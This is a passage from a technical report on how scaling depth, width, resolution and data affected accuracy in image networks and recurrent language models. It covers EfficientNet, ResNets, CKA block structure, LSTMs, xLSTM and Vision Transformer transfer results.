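Compute grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution. Raising φ by one therefore multiplies compute by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.92. Tan and Le found the three constants by trying a small grid of values on B0 with twice its compute, then used the same constants to build seven larger networks. The largest, B7, reached 84.3 percent accuracy with 66 million parameters, matching the best earlier network, which had 557 million.

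The advantage was smaller on other designs. For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, compound scaling reached 78.8 percent accuracy, against 78.1 for extra depth alone at about the same compute. Tan and Le acknowledged that constants fitted directly to a large network might work better, but that search would have taken too much compute. They assumed that the best ratios for a small network would also suit one with about a hundred times the compute.

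### Ratios that changed with the length of training

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption by training at full scale. They trained residual networks with 26 to 400 layers, a quarter to twice the standard width, and image resolutions of 128 to 448 pixels, all for 350 epochs (passes through the training images). Among the smaller networks, error fell roughly as a power law in compute, and it mattered little whether the compute went to depth, width or resolution. Among the larger networks, which take the most compute to train, the power law broke down, and networks with the same compute had very different errors depending on how they were scaled.

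They then compared depth with width at three training lengths, starting from a 101-layer network and either adding layers, up to 400, or widening it up to twofold. After 10 epochs, widening gave better accuracy for the same running time. After 100 epochs, the better choice depended on the image resolution. After 350 epochs, adding layers was better by a large margin, and widening sometimes lowered accuracy even though they had strengthened the regularisation for larger networks.

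Bello and colleagues suggest that the reason is overfitting. Widening adds many more parameters than deepening, especially if the new layers go into the early part of the network, where layers have few channels. In a 10-epoch run the network trains on each image only ten times and has little chance to memorise it, so the extra parameters do no harm, but over 350 epochs they lead to overfitting. This explanation is consistent with the practice of groups that train on 300 million images for about 40 epochs, who also choose width.

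This result is compatible with that of Zagoruyko and Komodakis, whose thin networks had as few as 16 filters in a layer. Bello and colleagues started from networks with at least 64, so they were testing which axis to enlarge when a network was no longer too narrow.

The apparent limits also depended on the training recipe. A 200-layer residual network reached 79.0 percent accuracy with the original 90-epoch recipe. Lengthening training to 350 epochs lowered accuracy by half a point because of overfitting. When Bello and colleagues added several regularisation methods, including stochastic depth and random distortions of the images, and weakened an older one to keep the total from being too strong, the same network reached 82.2 percent. This 3.2-point gain is about as large as the one Tan and Le got by quadrupling compute with the compound rule.

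Bello and colleagues warn that scaling rules found with small networks or short runs can fail for large networks and long runs, and that rules found around one starting network carry over its flaws. Tan and Le had fitted their constants to B0, whose design came from a search at one fixed resolution. Their rule raised the resolution to 600 pixels for B7, whereas Bello and colleagues found that gains faded beyond 320. Lowering the resolution of the larger EfficientNets gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy. Residual networks scaled by the new rules ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets of similar accuracy on Google's TPU chips. B7 was still slightly more accurate than the largest residual network, at 84.7 percent against 84.4.

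The best ratio also depends on whether a developer wants to save operations or running time. *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021) proposes putting most of the growth into width, because running time depends heavily on how many intermediate values the network computes, and widening adds the fewest of them. Ratios chosen to save operations can therefore be wrong for a developer who pays for computing time by the hour.

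### Layers that resemble each other

Accuracy curves show a limit only when it is near, so a measurement inside the network might show it earlier. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) adapted centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two layers from 0 to 1.

To compute it, researchers run the same images through the network. For each layer they make a table of how similar its outputs are for every pair of images, and subtract the row and column averages. They then compare the two layers' tables, K and L:

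CKA = (K·L) / √((K·K) × (L·L))

Here K·L means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose there are three images and each layer produces one number per image. The first layer gives 1, 1 and −2, so it groups images one and two together and separates image three. A layer that gives 2, 2 and −4 scores 1 against the first, because it groups the images the same way and overall scale doesn't affect the score. A layer that gives 1, −2 and 1 pairs the first image with the third and scores 0.25.

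To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer network from different random starts and checked how often a layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one in the same position. It was 99.3 percent of the time with CKA and 45.4 percent with the best of the older methods they tried.

Kornblith and colleagues then repeated the layers of a plain network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but the larger multiples reduced it. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. To test whether those layers were useful, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the output of each layer. Probe accuracy rose from layer to layer in the shallower networks, but in the deepest it stopped rising less than halfway through. A residual network of 62 layers did not show this pattern.

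In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare all pairs of layers in residual networks of many sizes. In very deep or very wide networks, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly identical outputs, which they called a block structure. Probe accuracy hardly improved within the block, and removing some of its layers made little difference to the network's accuracy.

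They also showed that the blocks depend on network size relative to the amount of training data. When they trained on fewer images, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had shown none on the full set. A block therefore looks like a direct sign of a data bottleneck. It would also take little compute to detect, since in a 110-layer network the pattern took shape within about 20 of 300 epochs.

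### Blocks as an early signal

Blocks would be useful for forecasting only if they appeared before accuracy levels off and were absent while it is still rising. This can be checked because the 2020 paper by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith reports accuracies, and their follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), reports which networks have blocks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

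| Layers | Width | Accuracy (%) | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1× | 94.0 | No |
| 110 | 1× | 94.3 | Yes |
| 164 | 1× | 94.4 | Yes |
| 38 | 2× | 95.1 | No |
| 38 | 8× | 95.7 | Yes |
| 38 | 10× | 95.7 | Yes |

Blocks do accompany poor returns here, but they appear too late to serve as a warning. Accuracy was already 94.2 percent at 56 layers, so nearly all the gain from depth had come before a block appeared at 110 layers.

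On CIFAR-100, the appearance of blocks was an unreliable sign of saturation for both depth and width. Accuracy stopped rising between 110 and 164 layers, at 74.0 and 73.9 percent, but blocks seem to have appeared only in deeper networks, so a forecaster waiting for them would have kept adding layers without improving accuracy. Among the 38-layer networks, the one at 8 times the standard width had blocks, but widening it to 10 times still raised accuracy from 79.8 to 80.5 percent.

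In the follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues also found that the blocks had a less fundamental cause than it first seemed. A small group of images that shared a simple feature, such as a blue background, produced far larger outputs than all the others and determined the CKA score. In another training run of the same network, the dominant images might have white backgrounds instead. When the researchers left the most dominant tenth of the images out of the calculation, the blocks vanished in all three runs they examined.

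Accuracy can also stay on a plateau after the blocks are removed. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training that stopped any single direction from accounting for more than a fifth of the variation in a layer's output. This eliminated the blocks, but accuracy was 94.4 percent at 110 layers and 94.5 percent at 164, barely higher than before and just as flat. On CIFAR-100 the penalty raised accuracy by about one percentage point at 224 layers, so the blocks may have done some harm, although the penalty could have helped in other ways.

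Similar layers don't identify the cause of a plateau. Kornblith and colleagues found them in plain networks whose accuracy was falling, probably because of the training failure that residual connections fix. Nguyen and colleagues found them in residual networks trained on too little data.

CKA itself is part of the problem. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes an experiment that lowered the CKA score between two sets of outputs to below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. According to *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), corrupting only 2 percent of the data points can drive the score almost to zero. High scores are also easy to overinterpret. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) takes strong similarity among late layers as evidence that they refine the result very little, but does not conclude that they copy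 one another.

### Where the limits came from

Tan and Le found that accuracy plateaued when they increased only depth, width or image resolution. These plateaus were bottlenecks between parts of the network, since increasing the other dimensions restored the gains. At the largest sizes, the limit was instead the number of training images. The best evidence comes from Bello and colleagues, who raised a 152-layer network's accuracy from 82.8 to 86.2 percent by adding 130 million images, labelled by a stronger network, to ImageNet. With ImageNet alone, a 420-layer network using larger images had reached only 84.4 percent, at five times the compute per image. Part of the gain from the added images may have come from the quality of their labels, as the network that produced them was 88.4 percent accurate.

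In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) accounted for this dependence on data by leaving a network out of his fits when extra depth or width raised the test error, classing it as "overly large for a given dataset subsample". That is reasonable for studying how error falls, but a formula fitted only to the remaining networks cannot show where error starts to rise.

Small tests gave misleading results because a small network, or a short run, rarely memorises its training images, so it can't show whether depth, width or resolution will cause overfitting first. Tan and Le's small grid search correctly showed that the three should grow together, but its ratios pushed resolution too high, and 10-epoch runs favoured width when full-length runs favoured depth. Bello and colleagues recommend training a few networks of different sizes for the full number of epochs, which takes more compute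 per run but avoids the long search for an ideal small network. An alternative that would take less compute is to shrink the dataset along with the network, so that the small experiment runs short of data as the large one will. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with fewer images show that this can reproduce the symptoms of excess size in a small network, though they did not use it to predict how a larger one would behave.

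## Recurrent networks, from stacked LSTMs to their revival

Until about 2017, most neural networks that handled text were recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and carried a memory forward. Their depth ran into a limit much like the one in image networks, and residual connections again removed it. Wider recurrent networks, however, were still improving when most researchers switched to another architecture.

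### How a recurrent network reads

A recurrent network keeps a state, a list of numbers of fixed length that serves as its memory. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the next token:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the state after reading it, and f is a layer that uses the same parameters at every position. The network predicts the next token from h_t, so everything it retains about the earlier text has to fit into h_t.

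Training works backwards through the same chain. If a word should influence a prediction 100 tokens later, the gradient has to pass through 100 applications of f, and it can vanish on the way, as it can in a deep plain image network. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases this problem with a separate memory c. In a common simplified form, the memory changes as follows:

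c_t = g_t × c_(t−1) + (1 − g_t) × z_t

z_t is new content, and the gate g_t, a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the memory, sets how much of the old content survives. A gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 37 percent of an entry over 100 tokens. A gate that stays at 0.9 preserves about 0.003 percent.

Reading tokens in order is slow on modern hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) gets its speed from doing thousands of operations at once, but it can't compute a recurrent network's state at token 500 before it has the state at token 499. Transformers avoid this wait during training. Attention lets each token draw directly on every earlier token, so a transformer can process all positions in a passage at the same time.

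### Depth in translation networks

Developers make an LSTM deeper by stacking layers, so that each layer reads the outputs of the one below. Google's 2016 translation system used one stack, the encoder, to read the source sentence and another, the decoder, to write the translation. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) report in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that plain stacks worked well up to 4 layers, barely with 6, and very poorly beyond 8. They thought exploding or vanishing gradients were probably the reason. Residual connections from the third layer up let them train 8 layers in each stack, and they expected much deeper stacks to work too.

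The depth limit on plain stacked LSTMs was probably a training failure, since a change that added no data or parameters overcame it. The evidence is weaker than for image networks, because Wu and colleagues describe the limit from experience and give no training errors for the plain stacks. As with VGG, the gains from adding layers below the limit showed no sign of it. In an earlier translation system that Wu and colleagues cite, each additional layer cut perplexity by nearly 10 percent.

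Even with residual connections, not every extra layer was worthwhile. *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation* (Miceli Barone, Helcl and colleagues, 2017) compared many ways of adding depth on English-to-German news translation. It used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with residual connections between stacked layers. The table gives the average BLEU over three test sets and the fall in held-out loss compared with the shallow network. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

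| Network | BLEU | Fall in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow encoder and decoder | 25.3 | 0 |
| 4-layer encoder, shallow decoder | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Shallow encoder, 4-layer decoder | 25.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, with separate attention in each decoder layer | 26.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 layers in both | 26.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 layers in both | 26.3 | 6.8 |

Miceli Barone and colleagues concluded that depth raises BLEU mainly when added to the encoder. But the largest improvement in loss from deepening only one side came from a deeper decoder. They suggest a deep decoder may handle fine points of German that BLEU, which compares sequences of at most four words, misses.

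The last two rows matter most for forecasting. Going from 4 to 8 layers left BLEU flat but cut the loss by another 3.7 percent, so a forecaster tracking only BLEU would have seen a plateau. BLEU did rise, to 26.8, when Miceli Barone and colleagues also put extra layers inside each time step, so that the network did more computation between one word and the next. That version had 215 million parameters, compared with 275 million for the 8-layer stack. As in image networks, the way depth was added mattered more than the amount.

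### Wider LSTMs

The best evidence on width comes from Google's *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016). The paper trained LSTMs with memories of 512 to 8,192 numbers on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a set of about 0.8 billion words of text.

| Memory size | Layers | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 54.1 | 3.99 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 48.2 | 3.88 |
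| 2,048 | 1 | 43.7 | 3.78 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 32.2 | 3.47 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 30.6 | 3.42 |

The first two doublings of width each cut the loss by about 0.1. The next two together cut it by 0.3, but that step also used longer layer outputs and stronger dropout, so width doesn't account for all of the gain. A different way of encoding the input words reduced perplexity to 30.0, compared with 51.3 for the best earlier single model. These results show no sign of a plateau. The best models were the largest that fitted into a GPU's memory, and the best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs.

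The runs did show one early sign of saturation, overfitting. Without dropout, the one-layer network with a memory of 8,192 got its perplexity down only to 37.9, and even with dropout, perplexity could be 6 points lower on the training text than on new text. Overfitting on 0.8 billion words suggests that data would have become the bottleneck if Jozefowicz and colleagues had kept widening the network. More text would have been easy to find, so this was a reason to expect only a pause in scaling.

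The benchmark also could not reveal a network's poor memory for distant text. Its compilers had shuffled the sentences, so nothing in one sentence helped to predict the next, and this weakness barely hurt a network's results.

### How far back an LSTM uses text

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured directly how far back an LSTM's memory reaches. They trained a standard LSTM on two small text collections in their original order, newspaper articles with 0.9 million training tokens and Wikipedia articles with 2.1 million. At test time they gave it only the last n tokens before each prediction, raising n from 5 to 1,000. Perplexity came within 1 percent of its value with unlimited text at about 150 tokens on the newspaper articles and 250 on Wikipedia.

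They then changed the state size, number of layers, word vector length, dropout rate and number of time steps used for backpropagation. These changes affected perplexity but not the amount of context the LSTM used.

The LSTM also used distant text crudely. Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled the words in different parts of a 300-token context and found that shuffling had no effect beyond the most recent 50 tokens. Replacing those distant words with random text did raise the loss, so the LSTM retained roughly what the earlier text was about but not its word order. Because the network had never seen shuffled or shortened text in training, Khandelwal and colleagues treat the measured losses as upper bounds.

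LSTMs also made poor use of distant text in a much larger experiment, which suggests that the tiny training sets were not the only cause of the limit. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, about 23 billion tokens, in passages of 1,024 tokens. They compared networks with equal numbers of parameters (leaving out the tables that turn words into vectors) and measured the loss at each position in the passage. LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start but worse on later ones.

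Splitting the results by position links the LSTMs' deficit to the amount of text the network has to remember. An average over the whole passage would have shown only that LSTMs were somewhat worse, which more parameters might have fixed. Khandelwal and colleagues had already found that extra size did not lengthen an LSTM's memory, so the two studies together gave a fair reason to predict that larger LSTMs would keep falling behind on long passages.

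It is unclear why LSTMs lose distant words. The fixed-length state could be the bottleneck, although enlarging it did not help. Training could also be the cause. An LSTM could in principle keep a distant word by holding its gates near 1, but training may not find that solution.

### Plateau or abandonment

Recurrent networks did hit limits, but researchers overcame the one on depth without abandoning recurrence, and had found none on width when interest moved to transformers. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, attribute the move largely to training speed. Google's translation system supports their explanation, because parallel hardware dictated parts of its design. Wu and colleagues placed each layer on its own GPU. They would have liked every encoder layer to read the sentence in both directions, but allowed this only in the bottom layer. Otherwise, each layer would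 have had to wait for the one below to finish both passes, and only two GPUs could have worked at once.

Later researchers had little reason to scale LSTMs further. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found very little literature on scaling them.

When researchers drop an architecture while it is still improving, its record is what medical statisticians call censored. If a patient leaves a five-year trial alive after two years, the statisticians know only that he lived more than two years. Similarly, we know only that the architecture's plateau, if it has one, lies beyond the largest network anyone trained.

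Mishandling architectures that researchers dropped before they plateaued distorts a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three architectures plateaued at 10, 100 and 1,000 times their original size, and that researchers dropped a fourth at 30 times while it was still gaining. If the fourth is counted as a plateau at 30 times, the estimated chance that a new architecture will get past 100 times is one in four. If it is left out, the estimate is one in three. The usual method in medical studies includes the fourth architecture, but only up to 30 times, where observation stopped. Three of the four architectures got past 10 times, and one of the two still under observation at 100 times got past that, so the estimate is 3/4 × 1/2, or three in eight.

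This correction assumes that researchers drop architectures for reasons unrelated to when they would plateau. This is only partly true of LSTMs. Slow training is not evidence about the loss that a larger LSTM would reach, but poor results late in a passage might be, so the correction probably overestimates how far LSTMs would scale before plateauing.

Censoring also makes warning signs hard to score. The fixed 200-token memory suggested that larger LSTMs would perform worse than hoped on long text, but hardly anyone trained such LSTMs, so this warning can't be scored as a success or a false alarm.

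### Old LSTMs on new data

Gundlach and colleagues trained ordinary LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the remainder. Ten times the compute reduced the remainder by about 19 percent for transformers (an exponent of 0.093) and about 14 percent for LSTMs (0.067). LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a remainder of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

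The LSTMs' loss kept falling without a plateau, close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, but less steeply than the transformers' loss. So a developer could always have improved an LSTM by scaling it up, but it would have fallen further behind a transformer scaled up equally. A 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper slope for transformers.

The result applies to LSTMs roughly as researchers built them in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because two layers did worse at every size. They scaled the model by widening it, without the extra depth that residual connections had made possible in translation. They concede that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's slope. Passages were only 128 tokens long, well within the range that Khandelwal and colleagues found LSTMs could use, so short memory is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

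### The revival

From 2023, a new family of recurrent networks removed the obstacle of slow training. The best known is Mamba, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao. Its state changes by a linear rule:

h_t = A_t × h_(t−1) + B_t × x_t

Unrolling this rule gives long products of the matrices A, which a computer can group in any way. It can multiply eight matrices in three rounds instead of seven by multiplying four pairs at once, then two pairs of the results, then the last pair. A passage of 1,024 tokens takes about ten rounds. This regrouping does not work for an ordinary LSTM, because its gates depend on its state, which makes its rule nonlinear in that state.

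Danieli and colleagues at Apple found a way to train LSTMs in parallel. Their method starts with a guess for all the states of a passage at once and replaces the LSTM's rule with a linear approximation around that guess. It then solves the linear problem in parallel and uses the solution as the next guess. In the worst case this takes as many rounds as there are tokens, which would save no time, but three rounds were enough for the networks they tested. Training ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step version.

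Researchers could then train recurrent networks with 7 billion parameters, hundreds of times the size of the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM, a GRU, a transformer and Mamba2, the second version of Mamba, on the same text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending of a short passage, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with four options per question.

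| Model (about 7 billion parameters) | Perplexity | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 | 69.8 | 26.6 |
| LSTM | 9.16 | 62.5 | 25.3 |
| GRU | 9.19 | 65.9 | 25.3 |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 63.0 | 23.1 |

All three recurrent networks had lower perplexity than the transformer, although extrapolating Gundlach and colleagues' trend lines to this scale would put the LSTM far behind. The benchmark scores add little support for the recurrent networks, since random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU and the LSTM did slightly worse than the transformer on HellaSwag.

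The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the LSTMs were different. To reduce the compute needed for the parallel calculation, Danieli and colleagues let each entry of the state depend only on its own past value, and the layers in between mixed the entries. They also replaced attention with the LSTM in a modern transformer design and added some parts of Mamba. So the success is partly due to a decade of improvements in everything around the recurrent layer. It does show that a model with nonlinear recurrent layers can reach transformer-level loss at 7 billion parameters.

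The widest comparison concerns xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM by a group that includes Hochreiter. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 Llama 2-style transformers with the same recipe, using 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For any given amount of compute, across almost five orders of magnitude, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

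Beck and colleagues also tested whether loss plateaus as models train on more data per parameter. They trained models on 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter, where 22 is roughly the compute-optimal ratio for transformers. At each ratio they fitted a power law of loss against compute, and the exponent stayed the same across ratios for both xLSTM and transformers. Small xLSTMs therefore kept improving when trained on far more data than is compute-optimal.

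The advantage seems to come from needing less compute. When Beck and colleagues plotted the compute-optimal models by size, xLSTMs and transformers fell close to one line, so a recurrent network was no better than a transformer with the same number of parameters. But it took less compute to train, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the passage length, while that for recurrence grows only in proportion to it. The same amount of compute can therefore train a larger recurrent network. As passages lengthened from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a fixed amount of compute shrank markedly, while the best xLSTM shrank only a little.

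Several of the researchers developed xLSTM and work at a company that builds on it, so an independent replication would be useful. In the earlier, less favourable comparisons they cite, linear-time designs only matched transformers, and hybrids of the two did better than transformers alone or, in some cases, pure recurrent networks.

The old objection about speed therefore no longer holds, and the objection that recurrent networks gain less from scale applies only to the 2017 design. It is still unclear whether recurrent networks make poor use of distant text. Danieli and colleagues found that a single recurrent layer could look up stored items perfectly in a synthetic test, but this does not show that it does so in ordinary text, and Beck and colleagues left long-context tasks to future work. Their average loss covers passages of 8,192 tokens, but they filled each passage with several shorter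 documents where these fitted, so many predictions needed much less context. Splitting the loss by position within long documents, as Kaplan and colleagues did, would test whether the new designs still fall behind on later tokens.

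## Image data and transfer, 2017 to 2025

Several of the plateaus in depth and width came from a shortage of training images, so between 2017 and 2025 researchers went from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs to collections of several billion images. More images kept raising accuracy for networks large enough to use them, but much less on some tasks than on others.

Most of this work measures transfer, which means training a network on one large "upstream" task and then using it for other "downstream" tasks. Researchers either fine-tune the network by continuing its training on the downstream task, or run a few-shot test by freezing the network and fitting a linear classifier to its outputs from a few examples per category.

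### A logarithmic law for data

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that networks and computing power had grown for five years while the standard training set had stayed at about a million images. They trained residual networks (ResNets) on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had labelled the images with 18,291 categories, and about 20 percent of the labels were wrong.

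They then used the trained networks as the starting point for COCO, a benchmark for locating objects in photographs, scored from 0 to 100. A 101-layer network that started from ImageNet scored 34.3, one that started from JFT-300M scored 36.7, and one that used both scored 37.4. Training on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images showed that the score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images D:

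score = p + q × log10(D)

Each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when networks had to label every pixel of an image. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Mahajan and colleagues also found it in a 2018 study of Instagram images.

A logarithmic law can't hold forever, because the score would eventually pass 100. Over a short range it is also hard to tell from a power law. In an invented example, the error follows a power law with exponent 0.05, falling from 70 percent at 10 million images to 62.4 percent at 100 million. A logarithmic law fitted to these two points predicts the error at 300 million images to within about 0.3 points, but at 100 billion it underestimates the error by almost five points. So the 2017 result was good evidence that gains would continue for a while, but weak evidence about how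 far they would go.

The measured gains were probably too small, as Sun and colleagues acknowledged. They had planned about ten passes through the data but stopped after four, while the score was still rising. Those four passes took two months on 50 GPUs. They had also based their training settings on experience with a million images.

### Plateaus from small networks and short runs

An earlier study had reported that object detection stopped improving at 100 million training images from the photo site Flickr. Sun and colleagues attributed this partly to the Flickr images, which were less varied and had noisier labels, but mainly to the networks, AlexNet and VGG, which were too small to benefit. Their own results support the explanation about network size. Replacing ImageNet with JFT-300M improved the COCO score by 1.87 points for a 50-layer ResNet and by about 3 points for a 152-layer one.

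*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) showed that a small network can stop benefiting from more data while a larger one keeps improving. The paper trained ResNets of five sizes on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k (14.2 million images) and the still larger JFT-300M. The smallest, a standard 50-layer ResNet, could do worse after training on JFT-300M than after training on ImageNet-21k. Testing only this network would have suggested that 14 million images were enough. The largest, with 928 million parameters, reached 81.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet after training on ImageNet itself, 85.4 percent after training on ImageNet-21k and 87.5 percent after training on JFT-300M.

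Stopping training too early also gave a false impression of saturation. The usual ImageNet schedule processes about 100 million images in total. At that training length, a network trained on ImageNet-21k did worse than one trained on ImageNet, and the larger dataset helped only when training ran three or ten times as long. On JFT-300M, the error looked flat over eight GPU-weeks but clearly fell over eight GPU-months. Developers often lower the learning rate when the error curve flattens, but doing so too early produced a much worse final network.

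### ResNets against Vision Transformers

The benefit of more data also depended on the architecture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and processes them the way a language transformer processes words. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this from examples.

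"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" (2020) compared Vision Transformers (ViTs) with ResNets by training both on 9, 30, 90 and 303 million JFT images and giving them a few-shot test on ImageNet. ViT-B/32, which needs slightly less computing time than a 50-layer ResNet, did much worse than that ResNet after 9 million images and better after 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal. The ResNets gained less from more data and levelled off sooner.

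Larger Vision Transformers performed better only when they had enough training data. The version with 307 million parameters did worse than the one with 86 million after training on ImageNet alone, about the same after ImageNet-21k, and better after JFT-300M.

On 9 million images, the ResNet did better than the Vision Transformer, but it was the wrong choice for any project with ten times the data. The slopes were more informative than the ranking, since the Vision Transformer's accuracy was rising faster as the data grew. Bello and colleagues found the same kind of error in choosing between width and depth, where the option that did better in short training runs did worse in long ones.

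Researchers moved from ResNets to Vision Transformers because, given enough training images, Vision Transformers reached the same accuracy with a quarter to half of the compute. Large ResNets were still improving with more data in the BiT experiments, so they are another censored case, like LSTMs.

### Where error against compute flattens

In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues varied network size, data and training length together, using up to 3 billion images and nearly 2 billion parameters. The table gives the best accuracy that three of their networks reached at any training length, in a few-shot test with ten ImageNet images per category.

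| Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 51.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| 86 million | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 76.8% |
| 303 million | 72.2% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

Increasing the training data from 30 million to 3 billion images added only half a point of accuracy for the smallest of three networks but more than nine points for the largest. Increasing network size from 86 to 303 million parameters added 0.8 points with 30 million images and 4.7 points with 3 billion. A forecaster who had seen only the results for the smallest network, or only those for the smallest dataset, would have mistaken the limit there for a general one. With 30 million images, training the largest network for longer eventually lowered its accuracy from 72.2 to 67.2 percent.

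Zhai and colleagues then took the best result for each amount of compute C and plotted error against compute. On logarithmic scales it followed a straight line for over two orders of magnitude but flattened at both ends. They fitted

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

Without d, the formula would give an infinite error at zero compute. But error can't exceed 100 percent, and a network that always guesses the most common category gets some images right. The constant d therefore flattens the curve for the smallest networks. A forecast that extends a straight line through very small runs will underestimate later gains because the line is too shallow.

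At the high-compute end, the largest networks performed worse than the straight line predicted, and the constant c in the formula represents the error floor. Zhai and colleagues took this as support for a performance ceiling on ImageNet. Ignatov's simulated curves show that the fitted value of c alone is weak evidence for such a ceiling. The formula also fitted some of Zhai and colleagues' other tests imperfectly, such as distinguishing pet breeds.

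### What 4,800 models showed about transfer

The flattening on ImageNet raised the wider question of whether improvements on one upstream task would carry over to all others. Several groups were spending heavily on a single enormous task in the hope that they would. Kornblith, Shlens and Le had supported this hope in 2019 by finding that accuracy on 12 other datasets rose linearly with accuracy on ImageNet, on a suitably transformed scale.

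Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, tested transfer with more than 4,800 experiments: 2,974 on Vision Transformers, 1,593 on MLP-Mixers (a related design without attention) and 249 on ResNets. The networks had from ten million to ten billion parameters. Each was trained on an upstream task, either JFT (303 million images in 18,000 categories) or ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 categories), and tested on more than 20 downstream tasks, which included satellite photographs and medical images. Google researchers had already trained most of the networks for other purposes, so nobody had chosen them to support a theory about transfer.

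Downstream accuracy rose with upstream accuracy, then flattened, and for most tasks the level it was heading for was well below 100 percent. Some tasks had already stopped improving within the range of the experiments. Abnar and colleagues described the relation with a power law in the errors:

e_DS = k × (e_US)^α + e_IR

e_US and e_DS are the upstream and downstream errors, and k and α set the shape of the curve. e_IR is the downstream error that would remain if the upstream error reached zero, so the ceiling on downstream accuracy is 1 − e_IR. With invented values of k = 1, α = 2 and e_IR = 0.10, upstream errors of 60, 40, 20 and 0 percent give downstream errors of 46, 26, 14 and 10 percent. Each step improves the upstream task by 20 points, while the downstream gains are 20, 12 and 4 points.

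They attribute the difference from the 2019 result to that study's narrower range of accuracies, since a gently bending curve looks straight over a short stretch.

#### The convex hull

Networks with the same upstream accuracy often differed widely in downstream accuracy because researchers had trained them with different settings. A curve fitted through all the points describes the average network, which depends on how many mediocre networks people trained. Abnar and colleagues instead wanted the best downstream accuracy available at each level of upstream accuracy.

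To find the best achievable performance, the researchers considered random mixtures of networks. Suppose one network scores 40 percent upstream and 70 percent downstream, and another scores 50 and 80 percent. If a fair coin flip decides which network answers each question, the pair averages 45 percent upstream and 75 percent downstream. A biased coin can reach any other point on the straight line between the two networks. With many networks, mixtures can reach every point inside the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points on the chart. The researchers fitted the power law to the upper edge of this shape, which marks the best downstream score achievable at each upstream score.

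To test the method, they held back the networks with the highest upstream accuracy and predicted their downstream results from the rest. The prediction error was about ten times smaller with the hull than with all the points. It stayed small with as few as 500 networks instead of 4,800, though 500 is still far more than most developers will ever train on one task.

The test shows that the curve extends well to slightly better networks, but it can't confirm the ceiling, which lies at an upstream accuracy that no network had reached. JFT's wrong labels may make perfect upstream accuracy impossible, in which case scaling can't raise downstream accuracy to the fitted ceiling. Abnar and colleagues mention this complication but leave it out of their formula for simplicity.

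#### The ceiling depends on both tasks

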